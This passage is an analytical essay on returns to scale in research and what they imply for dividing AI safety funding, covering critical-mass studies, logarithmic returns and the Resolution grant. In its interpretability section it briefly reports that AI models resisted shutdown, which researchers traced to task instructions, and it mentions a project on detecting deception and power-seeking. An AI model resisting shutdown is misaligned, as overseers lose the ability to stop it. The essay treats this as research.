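Above the bend, the loss from splitting a group depends on how steeply quality rises with size. In physics, quality rises by only about 0.05 points for each extra person, so dividing a department of 60 into two departments of 30 would lower quality by about 1.5 points out of 100. In applied mathematics, quality still rises by about 0.4 points per person above the bend, so dividing a group of 40 into two groups of 20 loses about a sixth of the total, which is still far less than the loss from splitting a group of twelve.

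Suppose quality stops changing with group size above the upper critical mass, N꜀. A recruit to a group larger than N꜀ then adds only their own work, at the group's existing quality of a₁ + b₁N꜀. A recruit to a smaller group of N people also raises everyone else's quality, so they add about a₁ + 2b₁N. This is the larger amount when N is more than half of N꜀, which is the lower critical mass. A new researcher is therefore most useful in a medium-sized group, one between the lower and upper critical masses.

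Kenna and Berche describe groups below the lower critical mass as vulnerable to extinction. But they derived that threshold from the group size at which extra recruits are most useful, and their data, assessments from a single year, can't show which groups later closed. The lower critical mass is also a poor target for someone founding a group from nothing. On the flat version of the curve, output per head reaches its maximum at the upper critical mass and stays there, so the upper critical mass is the more efficient size to aim for. An applied mathematics group at its lower critical mass has little more than half the quality per head of one at the upper.

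### No floor

People often use "critical mass" to mean a size below which good research is impossible. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015) says there is clearly no such threshold. The lower critical mass doesn't show up in the data as a jump or even a bend, and the upper one is only a change of slope. The smallest group of statisticians, two people at Greenwich, scored 23 when the average was 36.5. In physics, Lancaster came top for quality with 26 people, while Cambridge had 141.

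The evidence therefore only partly supports premise 3 of the dilution argument, that an effort below a certain size achieves little or nothing. Small groups did worse per head, much worse in applied mathematics, but they didn't fail.

Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Critical masses for academic research groups*, concluded that concentrating money in ever fewer, larger institutions was unjustified. Adding staff to a large group produces more research of the same quality, but adding them to a medium-sized group also improves the work of the people already there. If the number of staff is fixed, however, moving one person from a large group to a very small one lowers the total, and the quickest way to raise it is to merge the small group into the large one.

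British universities were arguing about this. Jump (2010), in *Truth in numbers*, asked both sides for their reactions. Wendy Piatt of the Russell Group, which represents large research universities, replied that a critical mass of excellence mattered, rather than numbers alone. Les Ebdon of Million+, a group of newer universities, said that 15 institutions had received 62% of recent research funding, with limited success. According to Coventry University's *Changing research policy*, the Russell Group later cited the study in a policy report as evidence of "maximum and minimum thresholds for group size". Kenna and Berche had rejected a similar reading.

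### Doubts about the estimates

Hendy suspected that the bend came from the grading. If four stars is the top mark, assessors can't distinguish excellent work from far better work, so the best groups will look more alike than they are. Kenna and Berche had considered a bias towards large groups, and replied that such a bias should make scores keep rising with size. That doesn't answer Hendy, because a ceiling on marks would flatten the scores. However, even the top-scoring statisticians, at Oxford, reached only 63 out of 100, so most groups were far from the ceiling. I expect the ceiling to explain some of the flattening in the strongest departments and little elsewhere.

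Reverse causation seems to me the more serious problem. Good groups attract money and staff, so quality may cause size. If that were the whole explanation, merging weak groups or splitting strong ones would not affect the quality of their work. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but think it is secondary, because if it were the main cause, quality should keep rising with size until groups reach a perfect score, with no bend in the trend. But a department can stop growing for other reasons, such as student numbers. A study that followed groups as they merged or split would be much better evidence than a comparison of different groups in one year.

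The bend is also less distinct than a table of critical masses suggests. In applied mathematics, the bent line explains 74.2% of the variation in quality, and a smooth logarithmic curve explains 72.8%. In statistics, a smooth cubic curve does slightly better than the bent line. The difference between the two slopes in statistics was not statistically significant, and Kenna and Berche got their estimate only after dropping the largest entry, a joint submission by Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities. They argued that it wasn't really one group, which is reasonable, but the submission covered 30 people, well above the supposed upper critical mass, and scored below average. The logarithmic curve still shows increasing returns, with total strength growing faster than headcount, but it has no critical size.

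Two other gaps matter for AI safety. Kenna and Berche left out engineering because they could find no clear pattern in it. The panels' scores are also only one measure of quality, and Berche and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.48 between physics groups' scores and their citation impact per head.

### Laboratories, universities and countries

Studies of individual laboratories suggest the opposite. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked British life scientists how many people worked in the groups they led, and counted the papers that 398 of these leaders had published over five years. The average group had 7.3 members, including its leader. Groups twice as large published only about 50% more papers.

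The leader's output seems to explain this. A straight line fits the data well, and on that line a leader alone publishes about ten papers and each additional member adds about two. A group of ten would then publish about 27 papers, while two groups of five would publish about 35 in total if the second leader were as good as the first. Cook and colleagues therefore favoured funding more leaders with small groups, unless junior staff cost less than a fifth as much as leaders.

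This is compatible with Kenna and Berche's results, because their groups are roughly departments. A biology department of 21 could consist of several small laboratories whose members see each other at lunch and read each other's drafts. Researchers may need many colleagues nearby without needing them all on the same project. The 60 studies that Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues reviewed suggest something similar. Studies of universities and institutes more often found that larger ones were more productive, while the evidence on laboratories and projects was thinner and mixed. The reviewers advised funders to decide case by case.

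AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a review by a group that studies the future of AI, compares whole countries as well. It covers eight studies, and the two that looked at countries both found mostly increasing returns. In one, more than two thirds of countries had increasing returns in research and development. In the other, which covered economics research, every country did except the United States. The results for universities were mixed:

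- British economics departments had constant returns, meaning that output grew in proportion to size.
- Returns in Dutch economics and business research could be increasing, constant or decreasing, depending on what a university specialised in.
- Among studies that counted teaching as well as research, most Australian and English universities had constant or nearly constant returns, while American ones had decreasing returns on average.
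- Within one Taiwanese university, the five departments whose size was least efficient had increasing returns.

AI Impacts suggests that a country could have too few universities even if most of them are too large. Similarly, the AI safety field could need to grow by adding organisations rather than enlarging existing ones.

The review is a weak basis for any such conclusion. AI Impacts calls its results preliminary and its search incomplete. The studies count papers, citations and patents, which needn't correspond to useful knowledge. Most of them use data envelopment analysis, which compares each university or country with the best performers in the same sample. At least one therefore always counts as fully efficient, however wasteful it is. The method also makes it hard to test whether a result is more than noise. The country figures include some research done outside universities, so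 the difference between countries and universities may partly come from measuring different things.

Even in the 24-way split, each AI safety effort would have more people (about 46) than every upper critical mass Kenna and Berche estimated, except 48 for business studies and the highest of their three figures for computer science. If each group worked in one place, the split would reduce collaboration only slightly, but these people work in many organisations and several countries.

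### The Resolution grant

In 2026 the field's largest philanthropic funders began to pay for much bigger organisations. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the most striking case. Resolution is a new nonprofit working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, leads it, and its founders come from that institute and from Timaeus, a smaller research nonprofit. Of the $160m, $108m is unconditional and $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant the funder's largest ever for AI safety.

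Resolution's stated reasons include nearly every source of increasing returns. It wants "a critical mass of world-class researchers" with overlapping areas of work, and a lot of compute to run both AI systems that help with the research and small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution adds in its launch post that a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. It expects AI companies to keep their best models from the public for long periods, and to share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. It also thinks one large organisation can raise money more easily than several small ones.

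The argument for having colleagues close by is stronger if superintelligent AI arrives soon. Resolution hopes that partial success in one area will fill a gap in another. For example, a theory of how neural networks learn might show when during training to intervene, while work on supervising very capable AI might show what to aim for. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is three years away, they get about six exchanges, which people in one building could have in a week. If superintelligence is thirty years away, the same delay matters much less.

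Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of launching. Kenna and Berche's upper critical masses for mathematics are well below this, so close collaboration between theorists wouldn't by itself justify that size. Resolution seems to agree, since it plans to split into research areas and give their directors substantial control over hiring and direction. Sixty researchers split evenly across five areas, for example, would be twelve per area, almost exactly the upper critical mass for applied mathematics. The case for keeping all five areas in one organisation then depends on the benefits of exchanging ideas and sharing costs.

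Those costs look large, since $160m for 80 staff is $2m per person. That would fund each of them for more than six years at $300,000 a year, the top of the range that Hobbhahn proposed for new organisations. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic rates, but a lot of the money is presumably for compute. Most compute can be bought in small amounts, and Resolution says it won't do large training runs, so this part of the budget reflects how much research it wants to do more than any minimum size. Security is a better example of a fixed cost, although Resolution hasn't published a figure for it.

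Concentrating researchers in one organisation can also harm the rest of the field. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce, that it may be taking them from organisations trying to start up, and that it doesn't plan to train people early in their careers. If those researchers would otherwise have led small groups, hiring them gives Resolution's staff more colleagues but leaves the field with fewer leaders, and Cook and colleagues' results suggest that leaders are particularly valuable. Resolution hopes to limit the harm by giving some of its grant to other researchers and encouraging funders to support smaller organisations.

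It is much too early to tell whether the bet will succeed. Making $52m conditional limits the loss if Resolution can't find the people. Coefficient Giving also says it doesn't think every organisation or idea should grow.

### Work by very small teams

Some of the field's useful work began very small. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) lists ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains new researchers, among the grantees that became most important but didn't look it at first. MATS was a side project by some students connected with a Stanford group when it received its first grant in 2019. That grant was $250,000, and Resolution's is 640 times as large.

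One research example is the set of experiments on debate that Irving described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems more capable than their human judges. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, in the hope that the honest one has the advantage. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested the idea by having people instead of AI systems argue over physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer.

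Barnes found and fixed one flaw in the rules after another, but could not fix one of them. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution. The experiment needed physics problems and people willing to debate them, which cost far less than a large cluster of chips.

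These examples show that a small project can matter, but they are weak evidence of how often one does, because student side projects that went nowhere are forgotten. Kenna and Berche's figures are averages, so they allow for many exceptions. Both projects also had more colleagues to draw on than their size suggests, since Barnes worked inside a large AI company and the students were at a university.

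Resolution credits small alignment teams with focus, strong leadership, distinct cultures and little time lost to coordination. But it complains that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. A few people can discover a flaw in debate using some physics problems, but getting a fix into a frontier model requires testing it on systems like the ones companies use and persuading engineers to adopt it. This work may well need an organisation of Resolution's size. But success may depend mostly on whether the companies want to listen, in which case a larger nonprofit would have the same trouble.

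## Why added research effort usually yields less

Fixed costs, specialists and colleagues produce increasing returns mainly while an effort is getting started. After that, returns tend to diminish because people solve the easy problems first and the remaining ones take more work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, turned this observation into the law of logarithmic returns, which holds that in a field with many different problems, each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of results.

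### The law of logarithmic returns

Suppose a field has 30 equally valuable problems. Ten cost $1m each to solve, ten cost $10m each and ten cost $100m each. Each group is worth as much as the one before but costs ten times as much, so the field has to keep multiplying its budget to get steady results.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems are one-off and not too similar, and that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He also assumes that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next most valuable.

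The curve follows from these assumptions. Let c₀ be the cost of the easiest problem and v the value of each, and let there be n problems in every stretch over which cost rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Solving every problem that costs up to c takes R = n(c − c₀) and yields nv ln(c/c₀). Writing the result in terms of R gives

V = nv ln(1 + R/(nc₀))

This has the same form as ln(1 + x/10), the diminishing-returns curve in the six-threat example. Results are almost proportional to resources while R is much smaller than nc₀. Once R is much larger, each doubling of R adds about the same amount, nv ln 2.

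The derivation assumes that researchers take the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt also considers a field where researchers know everything and start with the best value for money, and one where they know nothing and work on all the problems at once. Returns are roughly logarithmic in both cases, so they should also be roughly logarithmic in real fields, where researchers' knowledge falls somewhere in between. Returns diminish a little more slowly when researchers work on everything at once, because each solved problem leaves more resources for the rest. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this matters much, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it answers.

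### A field of 100 problems

Cotton-Barratt's own illustration has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes one unit of work, and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before. The last takes 125 units, and all 100 together take 2,610. (Cotton-Barratt's total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem.)

If researchers take the easiest problems first, 200 units of work solve 49 problems, 400 solve 62, 800 solve 76 and 1,600 solve 90. Each doubling adds 13 or 14 problems, as the law predicts. But the law fails early on, when the problems all take about the same amount of work. Five units solve four problems and ten units solve eight, so returns have hardly begun to diminish. The law also fails late, because the field runs out of problems. Doubling the work from 1,600 to 3,200 units solves only ten more.

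The law also fails if one discovery matters far more than the rest. Results then stay low, jump when somebody makes the discovery, and level off again. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating such a field as a single problem of unknown difficulty, which needs a different model. Research on misaligned AI might be like this if one method could make any system pursue the goals its developers intended. Returns wouldn't diminish at all if harder problems were worth proportionately more.

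The same 100 problems can be used to estimate the loss from spreading effort. This table compares the number solved under three approaches: working on all of them equally at once, picking one at random and finishing it before picking another, and taking the easiest first. Cotton-Barratt calculated the first result, and the others can be calculated from the same list of difficulties.

| Units of work | All at once | Random order (average) | Easiest first |
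|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | about 8 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 58 | about 38 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 81 | about 76 | 94 |

With 200 units, working on everything at once solves 16 problems, a third as many as taking the easiest first. Someone who knew which problems were easy could have solved the same 16 with 24 units. The other 176 units went into 84 problems that remain unsolved, at about 2.1 units each, when the easiest of them needs 2.2. The shortfall in problems solved shrinks to 28% with 1,000 units and 14% with 2,000, and disappears with 2,610, which is enough to solve every problem. Spreading effort therefore does the most harm when resources are small, or when the field needs results before it can finish what it has started.

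Avoiding the loss requires knowing which problems are easy. A field that concentrates without knowing this does worse than one that works on everything, because it keeps getting stuck on hard problems before reaching easier ones. If it starts with the hardest problem, it solves only that one with 200 units. But rough knowledge is nearly as good as exact knowledge. A field that knows only which 50 problems are the easier half, and spreads 200 units evenly over them, solves 43.

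The model leaves out fixed costs, and adding them changes the result. Suppose that starting work on any problem takes two units, for hiring and equipment. A field with 200 units that starts on all 100 problems uses every unit on starting and solves none. It would solve 39 by taking the easiest first, or about seven by taking them in random order. If it doesn't know which problems are easy, its best plan is to start on about 30 chosen at random and divide the remaining units equally among them, which solves about 11. As with the S-shaped curve, the best number of efforts is well above one but well below the maximum.

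### The neglectedness formula

The rule that donors should favour neglected problems follows from logarithmic returns. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often judge a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines these so that they multiply:

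- **Importance** is the value gained for each percentage point of the problem solved.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources.

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the value of one more dollar. This is true by definition for any returns curve. Assuming logarithmic returns also means assuming that tractability stays the same as resources grow. If the fraction of the problem solved is a constant plus T ln R, where T is tractability and R is resources, the next dollar solves T/R of the problem. Its value is therefore importance × T × 1/R, where 1/R is neglectedness. If two threats are equally important and tractable, but one gets $10m a year and the other gets $100m, the next dollar does ten times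 as much good on the first.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability varies less than people suppose. It assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. The author thinks that such an increase would give humanity a better than 10% chance on most solvable problems, including building a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than typical would be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Importance can vary more: the post cites estimates of existential risk over the next century of 0.1% from nuclear war and about 30% from AI, a 300-fold difference. On that view, importance and neglectedness should usually determine where the next dollar goes.

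The formula works badly for very small efforts, which matter most to the dilution argument. When an effort has no money, 1/R is infinite, so the first dollar appears to be worth an infinite amount. On the full curve, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/(nc₀ + R), which stays finite. When funding is below nc₀, a threat with even less funding is hardly a better place to give.

Two readers of the post gave examples of very small efforts for which the formula fails. One argued that when Covid emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but doubling spending from $1m to $2m would have given no real chance of vaccinating billions of people, while doubling it from $100bn to $200bn would have. This reader called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption to use until you know something about the problem. The other had looked into adaptation to extreme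 heat and couldn't find any organisation working on it to fund, so neglect was a sign that money had nowhere to go. The post itself gives the example of problems that nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation.

Neglect also doesn't matter if returns don't diminish. The post's example is a heap of rubbish in a backyard, where the cost of hauling away another load doesn't depend much on how many loads have already been removed.

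### Evidence from science funding

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested for diminishing returns among 374 Canadian university researchers in three disciplines who had all won grants from the same national council in 2002. They compared each researcher's funding over four years with four measures of impact, and fitted a curve in which impact is proportional to funding raised to the power b. If b is 1, doubling the grant doubles the impact. Returns diminish if b is below 1 and increase if it is above 1.

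| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations of those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the most cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

A value of 0.40 means that a researcher with twice the grant published about 32% more papers. Eleven of the twelve values are below 1, but the difference is statistically significant for only seven. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers.

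Judging by citations, splitting money between two researchers also tended to lead to bigger discoveries than giving it all to one. Researchers with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than the best paper of someone with an average grant. But the same money would fund two researchers with average grants, and researchers varied so much that the better of the two would usually produce a more cited paper than the one with the large grant. The best paper from the single large grant got 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best from the pair. Two small grants also produced 20% more very highly cited papers than one large one.

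People with large grants may be better researchers, and if so, the table overstates the effect of money. Fortin and Currie therefore also checked whether researchers' output changed when their funding did. Those whose grants grew in the following four years did not, on average, publish more than before. This is stronger evidence than comparing different people, although papers can appear years after the funding.

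A complication in the animal biology data matters more for AI safety. Output seemed not to depend on the grant at all below about $25,000 a year. When only researchers above that level were counted, the value for papers rose from 0.40 to 0.98, meaning that papers increased almost exactly in proportion to funding. Much of the apparent diminishing return therefore came from people who published steadily on tiny grants. They could do so because their universities paid their salaries and the grants covered only running costs such as supplies and students.

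AI safety grants often have to pay the salaries too. Suppose a biologist's salary and laboratory cost $125,000 a year on top of the grant. Doubling the grant from $25,000 to $50,000 then raises the full cost by only 17%, while the fitted curve predicts 32% more papers. Measured against full cost, the same data show increasing returns, so the larger grant is better value. The study is good evidence against giving extra money to researchers who already have enough to work with, but weak evidence for dividing a salary budget among more people than it can employ.

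Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed the wider literature on grants to individuals and groups. They screened 3,567 articles and kept 92, of which 24 had data on how the size of funding relates to performance. Most of these 24 found that returns diminished or stagnated above some threshold, which varied by field and country. The arguments in the 92 papers heavily favoured dispersal, but this is weak evidence because 28 of the papers were opinion pieces, editorials and the like. Nearly half of the 92 papers covered medicine, and more than half were about the United States or Canada. In an article for Research Professional News, the reviewers called the results "not clear-cut".

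Finding diminishing returns only above a threshold is compatible with an S-shaped curve. The review also describes studies of centres of excellence (large, well-funded research units), which mostly found benefits from concentration. The reasons given included flexible long-term money, shared equipment and easier recruitment.

A field can also become too large for new ideas to spread. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in fields with very many new papers each year, a new paper is unlikely to disrupt existing work. The few new papers that become highly cited don't do so by gradually gaining readers. Chu and Evans think people with too much to read fall back on well-known papers.

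Their supplement gives another explanation that the data cannot rule out. Small, young fields may try many ideas until they settle on a fruitful one, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, a field's age would explain both its size and its settled ideas, and splitting a large field into smaller ones wouldn't make it more original. AI safety is very small compared with most of the 241 subjects, so this kind of crowding is more likely in its most popular specialities than across the whole field.

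Studies of technology over time also suggest that added effort yields less, as the studies of grants do. J. W. Scannell, writing for the OECD, notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?* points out that approvals per year stayed roughly constant while the number of drug researchers grew. Logarithmic returns produce this pattern when spending grows by a steady percentage, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, uses drug approvals as one of several examples. But regulation and the quality of existing drugs also changed over those sixty years, so harder problems may not be the only cause.

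Whether returns diminish can depend on the unit used to measure them. The blog Slate Star Codex describes a finding that 18 times as many people work on transistors as in 1971, while the number on a chip still grows by about 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributes far less percentage growth than in 1971. But chips have gone from a few thousand transistors to many millions, so each researcher now adds far more transistors. AI safety has no agreed unit, and returns measured in papers, flaws found or the probability of avoiding a catastrophe could follow quite different curves.

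### Where AI safety lies on the curve

No comparable data exist for AI safety, only guesses. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that returns to work on AI risk were roughly logarithmic even at the smallest scale, or perhaps slightly increasing over the first $100m or 100 people. Another replied that some cost-effectiveness estimates had assumed logarithmic returns, but only for the first $3bn or so. A sceptic doubted that there were easy problems to solve first, because the field had no settled theory. The sceptic also thought it unclear whether the field's past work, apart from recruiting people, had done more good than harm.

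The first guess's figures of $100m and 100 people are consistent only if the $100m is a total over several years. At Hobbhahn's $100,000 to $300,000 per person, 100 people cost $10m to $30m a year.

The guess also has very different implications depending on whether it applies to the whole field or to each threat. The field as a whole passed 100 people some years ago. But if each threat type has its own curve, the efforts in the 24-way split, with about 46 people each, would all still have increasing returns. An even split over 11 threats would give each about 100 people.

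Even if returns to a small effort increase slightly with size, splitting it would lose only a modest amount. Suppose, for illustration, that the results of an effort of up to 100 people grow as its headcount to the power 1.2. Dividing 100 people evenly between two threats would then lose 13% of the total. That could easily be worth it if the second threat turned out to be the one that mattered. A serious loss requires something closer to a hard threshold, such as security costs that a small effort can't afford.

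A threat's position on the curve can also change even if no researchers join or leave. New AI models bring new problems, some of them easy, which can move an old effort back towards the start of its curve. Better tools reduce the work needed to solve existing problems.

### Interpretability and crowding

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how an AI model does what it does from the numbers inside it. It is the obvious place to look for crowding, because it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Of about 2,300 AI safety papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, about 28% were about interpretability in general. Only nine were about AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. The gap in actual effort is probably smaller, because a lot of safety work never goes to conferences.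 Interpretability is an approach rather than a threat type, so it can show whether returns diminish, but not whether the field covers too many threats.

Counting projects by area is difficult because many belong to several. *Research Projects*, from the research fellowship SPAR, lists 137 projects for the spring 2026 round. One aims to spot signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model and halt the model before it acts. SPAR labels this project alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so moving its team from interpretability to control would change very little.

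Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks interpretability is too popular compared with other areas. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said people should expect it to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", partly because it is so absorbing and has better teaching materials than newer areas. He also worried that too few people seemed excited about methods for making AI safe, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

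Nanda advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area, but he didn't conclude that everyone should leave his own. He said that people in AI safety greatly overestimate how easily researchers can move between areas, and that he would be much less effective elsewhere.

The faster returns diminish, the larger the personal advantage a researcher needs to justify staying in a crowded area. Suppose interpretability has 200 people and an equally important and tractable area has 20. With logarithmic returns, an average newcomer adds ten times as much in the smaller area, so someone should choose interpretability only if they would be at least ten times as productive there. But if results grow as headcount to the power 0.75, close to Fortin and Currie's values for citations in biology and ecology, the newcomer adds only 1.8 times as much in the smaller area. Plenty of people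 could be nearly twice as productive in work that suits them. Career advice based on neglectedness therefore relies heavily on returns being logarithmic, not just diminishing.

Some criticism of interpretability is about tractability. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic argued that existing work was far from useful and explained little of what makes models perform well, although a new field might improve. If that is right, the area would have been a poor choice even with ten people in it. A critic on LessWrong asked what an hour of interpretability research adds, given limited funding, compared with an hour of something else. Defenders replied that effort isn't interchangeable, and that interpretability had improved their understanding of how AI models learn.

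The area shows signs of crowding. It bet most heavily on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and they have fallen short of early hopes. Nanda said some researchers were still doing the kind of work that was popular three years earlier, such as interpreting small models trained on simple algorithms, and that he no longer found such work very productive. This resembles the attachment to familiar work that Chu and Evans found in much larger fields.

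But easy problems also remained after hundreds of people had joined the area, perhaps because many of them were working on the hard ones. For example, Nanda and a colleague investigated reports that AI models resisted being shut down. They began by reading the model's written reasoning, and found that it had been told to finish some maths problems and treated this as the priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared. The project needed no advanced technique, and Nanda said anyone could do similar work with a publicly available model.

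Nanda's team has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to using whatever methods help with specific safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges other researchers to do the same, choosing problems that suit their particular strengths and checking their progress with experiments. This advice makes sense if returns diminish and many useful problems are within reach. A critic on LessWrong objected that a generation of AI safety researchers has "a very marginalist mindset", and that much of the field no longer tries to do work that could solve misalignment. The objection is strong if solving misalignment is an indivisible project, because someone following the greedy rule would never start it.

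## What changes when the threshold and the threat are unknown

If solving misalignment is an indivisible project, it has a threshold, but nobody knows even roughly where it lies. If the threshold might be low, several small efforts can be better than one large one. Nobody knows which threats will matter most, either, but that uncertainty favours spreading effort only if returns diminish.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

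Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns is about a whole field of problems. In an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he considers a single problem with a difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem. The returns curve is therefore a step, but a funder who doesn't know D can only estimate the chance that a given sum will be enough, and that chance rises gradually with the sum.

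Suppose the threshold D is equally likely to be $1m, $2m, $4m, $8m or $16m. The first $1m buys a 20% chance of success. The next four increases of 20 percentage points cost $1m, $2m, $4m and $8m. Averaging over the possible thresholds replaces one large step in the chance of success with five smaller steps that get further apart, so returns diminish.

Cotton-Barratt uses a smooth version of this. Let x be the smallest sum that could plausibly solve the problem and y a sum that surely would, with D equally likely to fall anywhere between them on a logarithmic scale. The chance that spending z is enough is then

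P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

for any z between x and y, and each doubling of z adds the same amount to it. Real beliefs would have a hump in the middle rather than being flat between two sharp limits, so this is only an approximation. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is still better than many of the estimates people use now.

### Dividing $10m when the threshold is unknown

In this illustrative example, a funder has $10m and faces several equally grave threats. If everyone knows that the threshold is $10m, the dilution argument is exactly right, because one effort with the whole budget succeeds while two efforts with $5m each both fail.

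Now suppose the threshold for each threat could be anything from $1m to $100m, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The middle of the range is still $10m, but the results are very different:

| Efforts | Money for each | Chance each succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | $5m | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | $3.3m | 26% | 0.78 |
| 4 | $2.5m | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5 | $2m | 15% | 0.75 |
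| 7 | $1.4m | 8% | 0.54 |
| 10 | $1m | 0% | 0 |

Splitting the money among four efforts is best, while splitting it among ten achieves nothing because each effort gets only the lowest sum that could possibly work. A funder who treats the middle of the range as the threshold will fund one effort and lose more than a third of what the money could have achieved.

The most efficient size for an effort here is about 2.7 times x, the lowest plausible threshold. The upper limit, y, doesn't affect this size. Raising y from $100m to $10bn halves every chance in the table but leaves four efforts as the best plan. Someone who thinks a problem is probably very hard should therefore be less hopeful, but this alone is no reason to concentrate funding on fewer efforts. It is more useful to debate how little money success could realistically take.

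Splitting also makes sense only if the threshold is quite uncertain. If the range of possible thresholds is centred on $10m, two efforts beat one only when that range is wider than $2.5m to $40m. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for not knowing a problem's order of magnitude is stricter still, because it requires that no tenfold range have more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. The whole range must then span a factor of more than 2,000. The example's range spans a factor of 100, so it assumes more knowledge than the test allows.

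The totals in the table are averages, so someone who mainly wants at least one success may choose differently. If the thresholds for two threats are independent, two efforts at $5m each have a 58% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for a single effort at $10m. But both thresholds may depend on the same unknown, such as how hard it is to get AI companies to change what they do. The two efforts would then succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success would be only 35%.

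### Topping up an existing effort

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) uses the same model to show why people are usually overconfident when they say that an effort is nearly large enough, which is a common argument for concentration. If an effort already has z₀ and a donor raises it to z₁, the chance that the donation takes it past the threshold is ln(z₁/z₀)/ln(y/x).

Suppose an effort has $10m and a donor could add $5m. A donor who is certain that the threshold is $12m will think the donation decides whether the effort succeeds. If the threshold could be anywhere from $1m to $100m, the donation raises the chance of success by only 9 percentage points, whereas the same $5m would give an effort on a threat no one has worked on a 35% chance. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism" about problems like AI alignment, meaning that contributors should expect that their work probably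 won't decide the outcome, but do it anyway if the stakes are high enough.

If an effort has spent $10m without success, its threshold must be above $10m, and the next million has a 4.1% chance of solving the problem, twice the chance estimated at the outset. A new effort of $2.7m still does better, with about an 8% chance per million.

The gap widens if the problem may be insoluble. Cotton-Barratt told a reader who asked about this that the value of working on a problem should be multiplied by the chance that it has a solution. If that chance starts at one half, it falls to one third after the first $10m fails, because failure is more likely if the problem is insoluble. The next million then has only a 1.4% chance of success, compared with about 4% per million for the new effort if its problem also has an even chance of being soluble.

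### When the costs are known

The main objection to treating the threshold as unknown is that people who know what the work involves should use that knowledge, as with the Covid vaccine. Eight billion doses at an illustrative $5 each would cost $40bn before any research, so the threshold must be at least that high. The reader who raised this example accepted that early work can attract later money, which could bring back something like logarithmic returns. But governments were obviously going to spend far more than a few million dollars on vaccines whatever the early work achieved.

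Cotton-Barratt makes a similar exception for a project with one part of unknown difficulty and another that is repetitive and predictable. If each effort in the $10m example also needs $4m for secure computers, a single effort has $6m left for the uncertain part and a 39% chance of success. Splitting the budget between two efforts leaves each with $1m for that part and no chance of success. A known cost of 40% of the budget per effort is enough to make funding a single effort the better plan again.

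How much of the cost is predictable varies a lot between kinds of safety work. The cost of finding a reliable way to tell when an AI model is lying is nearly all uncertain, and a small team could conceivably do it. The cost of stockpiling masks for every hospital in a country is nearly all predictable, but a tenth of the money buys about a tenth of the masks, so there is no threshold unless the stockpile is useless until it covers everyone. The case for concentration is strongest for a project with a large predictable cost and no value until it is finished, such as a secure laboratory.

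### How sure a funder must be about the threat

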